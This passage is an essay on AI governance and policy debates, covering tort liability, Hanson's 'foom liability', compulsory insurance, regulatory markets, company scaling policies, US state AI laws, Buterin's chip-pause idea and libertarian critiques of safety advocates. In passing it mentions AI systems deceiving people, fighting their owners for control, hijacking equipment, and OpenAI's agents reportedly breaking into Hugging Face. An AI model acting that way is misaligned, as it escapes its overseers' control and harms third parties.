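Courts would have to estimate all these probabilities. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million instead of one in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall from $10 billion to $100 million, and AI experts' estimates differ by more than that factor of 100. Legislators also need some estimate of the danger to decide how strict a rule should be, but they can revise a rule for the whole industry, while each jury would have to make its own estimate.

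Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows most about the model. Max More had similarly argued that no planner could collect the knowledge that producers have.

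### Foom liability and compulsory insurance

Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula in 2023. "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself until it is far more powerful than anything else. Hanson thought this unlikely, but he suggested "foom liability" for people who worried about it. The owner of an AI that did harm would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

Here *H* is the harm, *M* is a fixed minimum, *F* is a number greater than 1, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI improving itself, deceiving people, or fighting its owners for control.

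If *M* and *H* are each $1 million and *F* is 3, an accident with no warning signs costs the owner $2 million, one with three signs costs $54 million, and one with all eight costs about $13 billion. A jury can count the signs without estimating the chance that humanity will die. But the formula doesn't determine *F*. If *F* were 1.5, an accident with all eight signs would cost only about $51 million.

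Peter McCluskey, who had argued with More in 1996 about whether the FDA was a spontaneous order, discussed the idea in *Foom Liability* (2023). At first he thought it amounted to a near-total ban on AGI. With a high enough multiplier it would, since no investor would risk money on a machine that could bankrupt its owner after a minor accident. Hanson's formula can therefore work as a price or as a ban, depending on the multiplier legislators choose.

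Compulsory insurance is meant for cases where a developer could not pay the damages a court awarded. A developer would have to buy a policy before training or releasing a powerful model. The insurer would lose money if the model did harm, so it would inspect the developer's precautions and charge more for careless work. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, and using punitive damages for risks that nobody could insure. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats insurance as one of four ways markets can measure and price AI risk, along with audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks.

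Insurers normally base prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to buy the insurance available and limited what they would owe beyond it. A similar law for AI would limit developers' liability for the disasters that safety advocates most want to prevent.

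If the law required insurance but set no limit on liability, insurers might refuse to cover the most advanced models. The requirement would then become a ban imposed by insurers instead of officials. A libertarian might trust the insurers' judgment more because they have money at stake. The government would still have to find and stop anyone who trained a model without insurance.

Dean Ball objects to broad liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he points out that innovation has often happened where the law limited lawsuits, as with COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches and social media. His examples show that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful inventions, but they do not all support exempting developers from liability for harm to strangers. American rocket companies must insure against damage to the public, and the government shares only the risk above the insured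 amount.

### When nobody is left to sue

Extinction would leave no plaintiffs, courts or solvent insurers. Weil's scheme can still influence a developer beforehand, because the developer fears having to pay for a near miss, even if one never occurs. The developer's executives do not have to believe that extinction is possible, as long as they expect a jury to believe it.

The sums soon exceed what any company could pay, however. Suppose in the earlier example that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive and has a one in a million chance of happening. Its expected cost is

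0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion.

Dividing by the 1% chance of the small accident gives damages of $8 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay an eighth of this, so it would take the danger only an eighth as seriously under the law as intended. If the chance of a small accident were 0.1%, the damages would be $80 trillion, and the company could pay only an eightieth.

The scheme is therefore least effective against an AI that gives no warning, like the well-behaved but defective one that Scott Alexander fears. Other failures do give warning. Hugging Face survived a break-in by OpenAI's agents and could identify OpenAI as the company responsible, so under Weil's rules it could have asked a court to make OpenAI pay for any larger disaster the attack had risked.

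A supporter of liability can reply that the threat of bankruptcy would make most executives cautious, even if the company's loss would be smaller than the harm to humanity. This is probably true of a company with profitable products to protect, but less likely to be true of a start-up with little to lose, or an executive who expects superintelligence to make him the richest person in history. An American court would also have little power over a developer in China, so liability in a single country cannot replace the treaty that MIRI wants.

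### Private regulators

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different use of markets in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of deaths from self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they knew how to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the license of any that failed to achieve the results.

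Clark and Hadfield distinguished regulatory markets from self-regulation because the government would set the goals. They hoped the chance of profit would attract talented people who would not work for a public agency. Eric Schmidt, who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry, has advocated a market in AI testing companies, according to Clark and Hadfield's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

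Private regulators might compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Clark and Hadfield's answer depends on a government that can tell good private regulators from bad ones. Officials could judge a regulator of self-driving cars by the number of crashes, but they could not wait for failures to judge a regulator of superintelligence, because one failure could cause human extinction. They would have to specify tests or precautions instead, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Clark and Hadfield concede that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

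### Companies' own promises

The least coercive approach is to let companies write their own rules. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. These policies are often called "if-then commitments". If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues development. Unlike liability, such a promise could in principle prevent extinction directly, because the company would stop before building a model that could cause it.

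A voluntary pledge to pause AI development depends on the company's willingness to keep it when stopping is expensive. Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protection.

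The earlier policy may have had some value despite the rewrite. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But a precaution that slightly inconveniences customers is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development while rivals continue. Anthropic gave up the promise that would have mattered most in a close race, and no court could hold it to the old version. A promise that bound all the leading companies would require each to sacrifice less, which is the reasoning behind Dario Amodei's later call for them to agree on a pace.

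### What legislators have passed

State legislators have meanwhile turned many of these promises into law.

| Bill | Outcome | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Precautions before training, yearly outside audits, and no release of models with an unreasonable risk of mass harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
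| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it in July 2026 | Similar duties, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Governor signed it in September 2026 | The state designates expert auditors, whom developers may hire or ignore |
| California AB 1405 | Governor signed it in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state from 2029 |

SB 1047 came closest to direct control. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required developers to be able to shut them down. In August 2024 legislators narrowed the bill by removing a proposed state agency for advanced AI and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just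 as dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also covers only very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their plans and follow them. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. Newsom's objection to SB 1047's threshold applied to this law too, so he probably cared more about the duties that legislators had left out.

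Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York had required developers to hire an independent auditor. The bill, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. These rules are a better safeguard than the credit-rating agencies had, although the developer still chooses the auditor. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report within thirty days, after removing trade secrets and other sensitive details.

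The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, so the law makes it harder for a company to break a promise secretly. The act does not authorize the auditor to stop a release or to require a strict framework. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new policy and a justification within thirty days, so Anthropic could have dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 even if the act had been in force.

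The penalties are small as well. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a safety framework and an auditor. For those developers, a $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. For a first violation that caused harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a maximum fine of 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or at least $10 million. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, which creates no new right for victims to sue.

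California's SB 813 resembles regulatory markets more closely but lacks the compulsion that Clark and Hadfield considered necessary. As of January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission on AI safety, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead requires an existing agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 2028. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI, the fact that the developer passed an approved audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a modest reason to seek an audit, but victims can still argue that it was inadequate.

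CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct audits of whether an AI system complies with state law, and the state can remove those who break the rules. The law thus regulates the private auditors who were supposed to make direct regulation less necessary. Many libertarians oppose registration requirements for other occupations because established firms can use them to exclude competitors.

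Legislators could also use liability law to favor developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, would protect a developer from lawsuits over certain disasters if the developer had published and followed a safety protocol and had not acted recklessly. The protection would begin at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore owe compensation for a disaster with 99 victims but nothing for one with 100. Weil's proposal has the opposite aim of making the largest dangers cost developers the most.

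### Liability first, then a pause

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to combine these approaches in a philosophy he calls "d/acc". The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. He cites the "freedom tag" from Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon as an example of the control he hopes to avoid.

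In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin considered an objection from AI safety advocates that superintelligence might be only six years away, which would leave too little time to build the defenses. He therefore asked what regulation he would support if the danger were great and close.

Buterin chose liability first because it does not depend on guesses about technology that soon go out of date. SB 1047 had defined dangerous models partly by their training cost, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million. Buterin would begin with the people who use an AI, since they decide what it does, and extend liability to the companies that supply and develop it because users may be unable to pay. He also suggested making owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe. This would encourage everyone to improve their security, but it would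 punish some victims of an attack. If OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers to cause a catastrophe, Hugging Face might have had to pay for the damage.

Buterin would turn to hardware controls only if he became convinced that liability was not enough. He wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that let it run only if three international bodies each sent it a digital signature every week. If any of the three refused to sign, all the chips would stop. Laptops would not need the component.

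A 90% cut in computing power would stretch a three-month training run to two and a half years, and a 99% cut would stretch it to 25 years. Better algorithms would gradually offset the cut. At the rate of progress that MIRI's drafters assume, they would make up for a tenfold cut in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. That is enough time for the pause Buterin has in mind, but not for the decades that MIRI might want. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, and expects that whatever a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later.

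He also worries that governments will exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. This worry has some basis in SB 315, whose definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The same weekly signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not keep an army's chips running while stopping everyone else's. A government could still order chips for its own use without the component, and only inspections would reveal this.

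Preparation for Buterin's pause would also have to start long before anyone knew whether liability had failed. Manufacturers would have to put the component into chips years in advance, and governments would have to set up the three bodies and force manufacturers to cooperate. Governments would need the power to stop the chips from the beginning, even though they would try liability first.

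## The charge that safety advocates became statists

Most of what Max More believed in the 1990s is compatible with laws on liability and private audits, but not with licenses, chip controls and treaties. Some libertarians who once debated with Yudkowsky or gave him money now accuse safety advocates of becoming statists. Critics mean different things by this charge. More thinks the advocates have given up hopes they once shared with him. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says they help big companies shut out competitors, and the investor Peter Thiel says they are preparing the way for a world tyranny. Other critics think safety advocates are merely afraid of change, or blame them for inspiring the companies they now want to stop.

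### A betrayal of transhumanist hopes

In 2023 More published an essay called *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He wanted people to consider the benefits of advanced AI as well as the danger. He also repeated a list, by the writer Rohit Krishnan, of eight conditions that would all have to hold before AI could destroy humanity. The AI would have to be deceptive, uncontrollable and able to act in the world, for example. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is

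0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

If each condition has a 90% chance of being met, the chance that all of them are met is 43%. The conditions are probably not independent, because an AI that can improve itself is also more likely to escape control. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions with other AIs, so people should add the dangers instead of multiplying the conditions. Four independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of about 19%. In reply, More said that he had also been uneasy about multiplying. He accepted Wood's method for the full range of dangers, but thought a list of obstacles still suited the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone.

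More denied that he wanted AI as fast as possible. He wanted to hold developers and users responsible through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance, much as he had recommended restitution in 1991. He objected to a central Department of AI because he expected companies to gain influence over it and officials to follow their own incentives, and he gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example. Wood thought regulators could tolerate mistakes that cause local "harm" and concentrate on preventing global "ruin".

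The charge of betrayal has some support from inside the safety movement. Rudolf and Florence recall in *Positive visions for AI* that the movement began among people who wanted an explosion of machine intelligence and the colonization of the universe. They think its visions of AI's benefits have shrunk as AI has come closer, partly because people who expect extinction concentrate on avoiding it. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* makes the harsher criticism that Yudkowsky was an absolutist both when he wanted one machine to control everything and when he later wanted no such machine at all.

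Safety advocates who want to postpone superintelligence have not necessarily given up on it. MIRI still says it would be tragic if humanity never built it, and *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reports that Bostrom agrees and sees a small chance that people will become too cautious. It would be evidence of betrayal if a safety advocate still opposed AI after researchers had shown how to control it, or no longer wanted to cure ageing. Yudkowsky's plans for human enhancement suggest that he has not abandoned such goals.

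### The Extropian reunion

More and Yudkowsky argued about this over Zoom in January 2026, with Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, at an event held by the transhumanist organization Humanity Plus. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described the speakers as four longtime friends and complained that the public debate had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

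Yudkowsky defended prohibition. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said that building any superintelligence as a "black box", a system whose reasoning its makers cannot inspect, would end badly. When More asked whether the problem was specific to the design of today's language models, Yudkowsky said it was not. He had become more pessimistic about transparent designs too, after seeing how carelessly people handled opaque ones. His main hope was to start with human minds running as software. A hundred "extremely paranoid" people in that form could alter one of their number, watch what happened, and slowly work up to greater intelligence.

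More answered that everyone is already dying of ageing, so blocking an AI that could cure it would also cost lives. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths, a thirty-year halt would cost

60 million × 30 = 1.8 billion lives,

or about 22% of the eight billion people alive. Someone who cares only about people alive now should therefore support the halt if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 22 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks the reduction would be much larger than that, and More thinks it would be much smaller. The calculation favors More by assuming that AI would cure everything at once, and it also ignores future generations.

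More also objected to a halt because he thought preventing AI everywhere would require government control so extensive that it would itself be an existential threat to freedom. He found the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book good storytelling but not proof, and asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against humans.

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do if someone built a superintelligence despite an agreement. He described the scenario he later published, in which the United States and China bomb North Korea's datacenters with conventional weapons. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who sides with the transhumanists, adds that Yudkowsky would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

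He wanted governments to control biotechnology as well, citing a "Moore's Law of Mad Science" under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The law is a joke, but a slow fall in the threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to do it. At that rate, the threshold would drop from 145 to 130 in about 22 years, and about seventeen times as many people score above 130 as above 145.

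Sandberg, who had called the Sysop an enlightened despot in 2001, was now readier than More to rely on governments. He thought nuclear weapons require control from above, whereas antivirus companies and friendly hackers can keep computer viruses in check without it. He placed AI in between. He said that treaties and their dull hundred-page documents influence behavior more than people expect, but that AI would become harder to monitor as it needed less hardware. He wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, though he admitted that all of them would eventually fail together. His most immediate worry was misuse, and he said he had nearly made a bioweapon with a language model's help.

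Vita-More relied on bargaining and human enhancement rather than law. She proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people would give some weight to an AI's preferences instead of only demanding obedience. She noted that the four of them were good people who had known one another for decades and still were not aligned. Her example supports living with disagreement among equals better than it supports trusting a machine that could overpower everyone.

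Yudkowsky said the speakers had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is mostly right, since all four want a future of long lives and greater intelligence. But More wrote in 2000 that survival alone would not be enough, and he still counts a permanent loss of freedom as an existential danger. So he might oppose a treaty even if he shared Yudkowsky's forecast.

### Baptists and bootleggers

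The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983 to describe an alliance behind bans on selling alcohol. Baptists sincerely wanted people to stop drinking, while bootleggers wanted legal shops to close so that they could sell more alcohol themselves. Andreessen (2023) applied the phrase to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where the Baptists are safety advocates and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that only big companies can afford to follow. He thought the bootleggers usually win. He wanted big companies to build AI as fast as they liked, but without a government-protected cartel, and start-ups and open-source developers to compete with them freely.

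This could happen through fixed costs. A license costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Sam Altman had recommended licenses for AI systems above a certain level of ability, though he also said he opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

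David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, made the accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic's Jack Clark had published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects.

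The charge can be checked against the policies AI companies have supported and opposed. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties, whereas a company seeking protection should favor rules that fall hardest on small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though the charge implies that leading companies should welcome safety laws. The evidence for regulatory capture is stronger for Altman's licensing proposal than for either bill.

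MIRI's treaty fits Andreessen's account in an unexpected way, because its ban on large training runs would mean that the owners of the best existing models never faced a better competitor. But the ban would also destroy most of what investors have paid for, the prospect of much more powerful models, and no leading company has asked for it. Andreessen would have a stronger case if a leading company that had fallen behind on research began to campaign for a permanent halt.

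### A road to tyranny

Thiel once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. At Oxford in 2023, he suggested that people should perhaps fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", quoted in The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*. He developed the idea in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. In Christian prophecy, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world before it ends. Thiel thinks such a ruler would now gain power by promising to save people from technology. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. In another lecture, quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), he called those two and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

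*EA as Antichrist* reconstructs Thiel's argument as a claim about economic growth that does not depend on the theology. If an economy stops growing, people fight over a fixed supply of resources. Thiel sees AI as the only technology likely to produce much growth soon, so a government that suppresses AI for safety would cause both stagnation and conflict. He therefore thinks people should accept more risk from technology than they otherwise would.

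Thiel describes his opponents inaccurately. Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research, not all science, and his treaty would leave separate countries in place. Bostrom, like Thiel, considers permanent stagnation a catastrophe, and he never endorsed world government on balance. Thiel also makes the argument harder to settle by calling people legionnaires, which, as Fortune (2026) observed, turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one. Bryan Caplan, in his case against world government, gives the same warning as Thiel in a form that people can test.

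The computer scientist Mark Miller raised a narrower objection in a four-hour debate with Yudkowsky. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Miller considers a superintelligent singleton the greatest danger and thinks a pause would make one more likely. That could happen if a pause stopped every law-abiding project while a secret or military project continued without close rivals. Yudkowsky doubts that rivals would help. At the reunion he said that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you much as an AI with a single goal would. The same could be true of a thousand AIs with one unfriendly goal each.

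In *AI doomers will doom us*, Vivek Haldar predicted how controls would spread. Inspectors would first look into every datacenter, and chips would have to report what they were computing. Since people can also train AI on ordinary processors, officials would then want to watch all computing, including encrypted work. They would monitor chip factories, then electricity use to find any hidden factories, and finally turn to other technologies. MIRI's draft would already monitor chip factories and use electricity records to find hidden chips, but it leaves ordinary computers alone and does not ban encryption.

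Haldar preferred the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for altering DNA. He wrote that they had done so without involving the government, but in 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its funding.

No government has adopted anything like MIRI's treaty, so nobody knows whether it would lead to what Thiel and Haldar expect. The American chip controls are the best test so far. They have been extended from sales to rentals, which supports the prediction that controls expand, but they have not turned into surveillance of the public. The charge would have stronger support if officials used powers over AI against political opponents, or extended them to technologies that cannot kill people on another continent.

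### Fear of change

Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008, when he considered in *Fund UberTool?* whether one company could improve its tools quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. He argued that tools sometimes help to improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually end soon, and he counted at most three really large ones in human history. If he is right, many companies and countries will have time to respond to advanced AI as it develops.

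By 2023 Hanson thought that much of the fear of AI was really fear of the future. He argued that every generation gives way to descendants with different values, and that people in 1500 might have been horrified by ours. He would count AIs among humanity's descendants and judge them by the same standard. Sandberg said at the reunion that natural selection favors only the spread of genes but "totally lost control" of humans, who turned out richer and stranger than that goal would suggest. He suggested that AI might surprise its makers in an equally welcome way. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that, since nature is also "pretty horrifying".

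Hanson's comparison is a fair reply to someone who would object to AI even if it harmed nobody. It is less convincing against the fear of extinction, because children normally replace their parents only after the parents die. Simple fear of change would also lead safety advocates to oppose other radical technologies, but Yudkowsky wants people to run as software, which most of the public would probably find more alarming than a chatbot. Hanson himself, in his foom liability proposal, treats a sudden AI takeover as a danger that could justify a special rule.

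Effective accelerationists go further than Hanson. They describe the growth of civilization as part of a physical tendency for matter to organize itself and use more energy, and think trying to hold it back is futile and wrong. Ben Goertzel's old objection to More applies here too, since a pattern can arise naturally without being good.

Each side also compares the other to a religion. The political scientist Henry Farrell, quoted in *Progress is good*, called Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" an "apostolic credo" and counted 113 uses of "we believe". These comparisons don't help anyone estimate the danger. The journalist Matthew Yglesias points to a simpler disagreement: most AI optimists do not expect superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to resemble the smartphone doesn't need courage to oppose a ban on it.

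### Warnings that helped start the race

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a 2025 article in the political magazine Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor accused safety advocates of causing what they feared. He argued that they made ambitious people want to build superintelligence by saying it was possible and would be enormously powerful. Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met one of its founders at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to safety research, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff then left to start Anthropic, citing safety, and effective altruists kept sending recruits to all these companies.

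In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared. He says both admitted that it might, and that neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

This is the best supported of the accusations, because several of the people involved have said they regret their part. But it is hard to say how much time was lost as a result. The modern boom in neural networks began with work at the University of Toronto in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017. Neither group needed Yudkowsky's warnings to see that AI was valuable. To confirm the charge fully, a historian would have to show that investors would have spent much less on AI without the warnings.

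Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake to happen again with governments. If advocates persuade American officials that AI will decide the future of humanity, he thinks the officials will develop it for the military instead of stopping it. He also doubts that delay would help, since he thinks the government becomes less competent each decade. He would rather repair institutions in general so they are ready whenever superintelligence arrives.

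In his argument about delay, he overlooks that many advocates want time in the hope that researchers will learn to control AI. That research can accumulate even while governments get worse. He does consider Yudkowsky's plan to enhance human intelligence first, and grants that it would help if all its assumptions were true. But even on very optimistic assumptions, he thinks developing the methods would take 25 years, and the enhanced children would need another 25 to grow up. He doubts that any ban could last that long.

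His forecast about governments had partly come true by the end of 2026. The Defense Department had signed contracts with several leading AI companies, and American officials talked more about keeping their lead than about limits. But the companies remained private, and the US government had begun to discuss AI safety with China.

### Who is a decelerationist?

Accelerationists call their opponents "decelerationists", or "decels" for short. Few prominent safety advocates use the word for themselves. Landau-Taylor describes a similar problem with "AI doomer", which opponents also invented. The movement first called its subject "AI safety", then switched to "AI alignment" when people with smaller worries adopted the older name, but it lost control of the new name too. Yudkowsky tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", but hardly anyone else wanted to use it.

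"Decelerationist" is a fair description of what Yudkowsky wants for AI, though it understates his proposal to stop. It better fits Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down. The term is misleading if it implies opposition to technology in general, because Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky all want faster progress in most fields. A LessWrong essay, *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, complains, much as More might have about the FDA, that a malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, six of them because of extra precautions by the World Health Organization.

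The word "statist" fits some other critics of AI better. People who want less economic growth, or who oppose AI because it threatens their jobs or fills the internet with bad writing, may welcome a slowdown whether or not AI is dangerous. Safety advocates sometimes ally with them, which gives accelerationists a reason to doubt the advocates' claim that AI is a single exception, especially if the allied groups then win restrictions unrelated to catastrophe.

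### How accelerationists rely on the state

Safety advocates can reply that their accusers also depend on government power. Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and he ended his 2023 essay by asking governments to work with companies and scientists so that the West would win. He also wanted officials to use AI to strengthen public defenses. Thiel cofounded Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful.

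Thiel partly concedes the point. In remarks published in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, he said that financial surveillance already makes it hard to hide money anywhere in the world, and he acknowledged that Silicon Valley has become closely tied to the government. His account of the danger therefore applies to his own industry as well as to Yudkowsky's treaty.

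The administration that Sacks advised also intervened in the market. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely with subsidies Congress had already approved. It also collected the tariff on H200 chips bound for China. The military contracts are weaker evidence against accelerationists in particular, because Anthropic signed one too.

These examples show that many accelerationists object to particular uses of state power rather than to state power itself. They do not show that a treaty on AI would be safe or wise. An accelerationist can distinguish between a government that buys software and one that forbids people to write it. A libertarian who considers taxation coercive will care less about that distinction. More's 1991 argument against state planning counts against both Andreessen's national campaign for AI dominance and Yudkowsky's ban.

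## Party politics after 2024: safety advocates against the tech right

Until 2024, a person's party was a poor predictor of their views on AI safety. When California legislators debated the AI safety bill SB 1047 that summer, Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House leader, opposed it. Two years later, rival groups of technology donors spent more than $110 million on congressional elections to influence AI policy. Donors who wanted little regulation gave mainly to Republicans, and most of the winners who had promised stricter rules were Democrats.

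The "tech right" is the group of technology investors and executives who allied themselves with the American right around the 2024 election. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump that July. Andreessen later said that Joe Biden's officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would let only a few large companies build advanced AI. Peter Thiel had once employed Trump's running mate, J.D. Vance, and had given about $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. When Trump took office, the people who had argued with Yudkowsky or funded his institute had allies in the White House.

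### From repeal to preemption

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not forbid them to train or release any model. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

Three weeks later Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also repeated Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company.

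The remaining rules were at the state level, so the industry's allies turned to preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the revolt, was worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate, so the vote is poor evidence that senators feared superintelligence. It did show that nearly everyone who wanted some law on AI, for whatever reason, could unite against preemption.

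Supporters of preemption kept trying.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Republicans try to add preemption to the annual defense bill | Congress leaves it out |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws and threatens to withhold some broadband money | An order cannot cancel state laws, and parts of it remain unfinished in May 2026 |
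| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years | Its authors divide it into smaller bills |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | One of its two authors begins to rewrite it in November |

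Even Trump's order made exceptions for state laws on child safety and data centers, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the moratorium had failed because "you can't preempt something with nothing."

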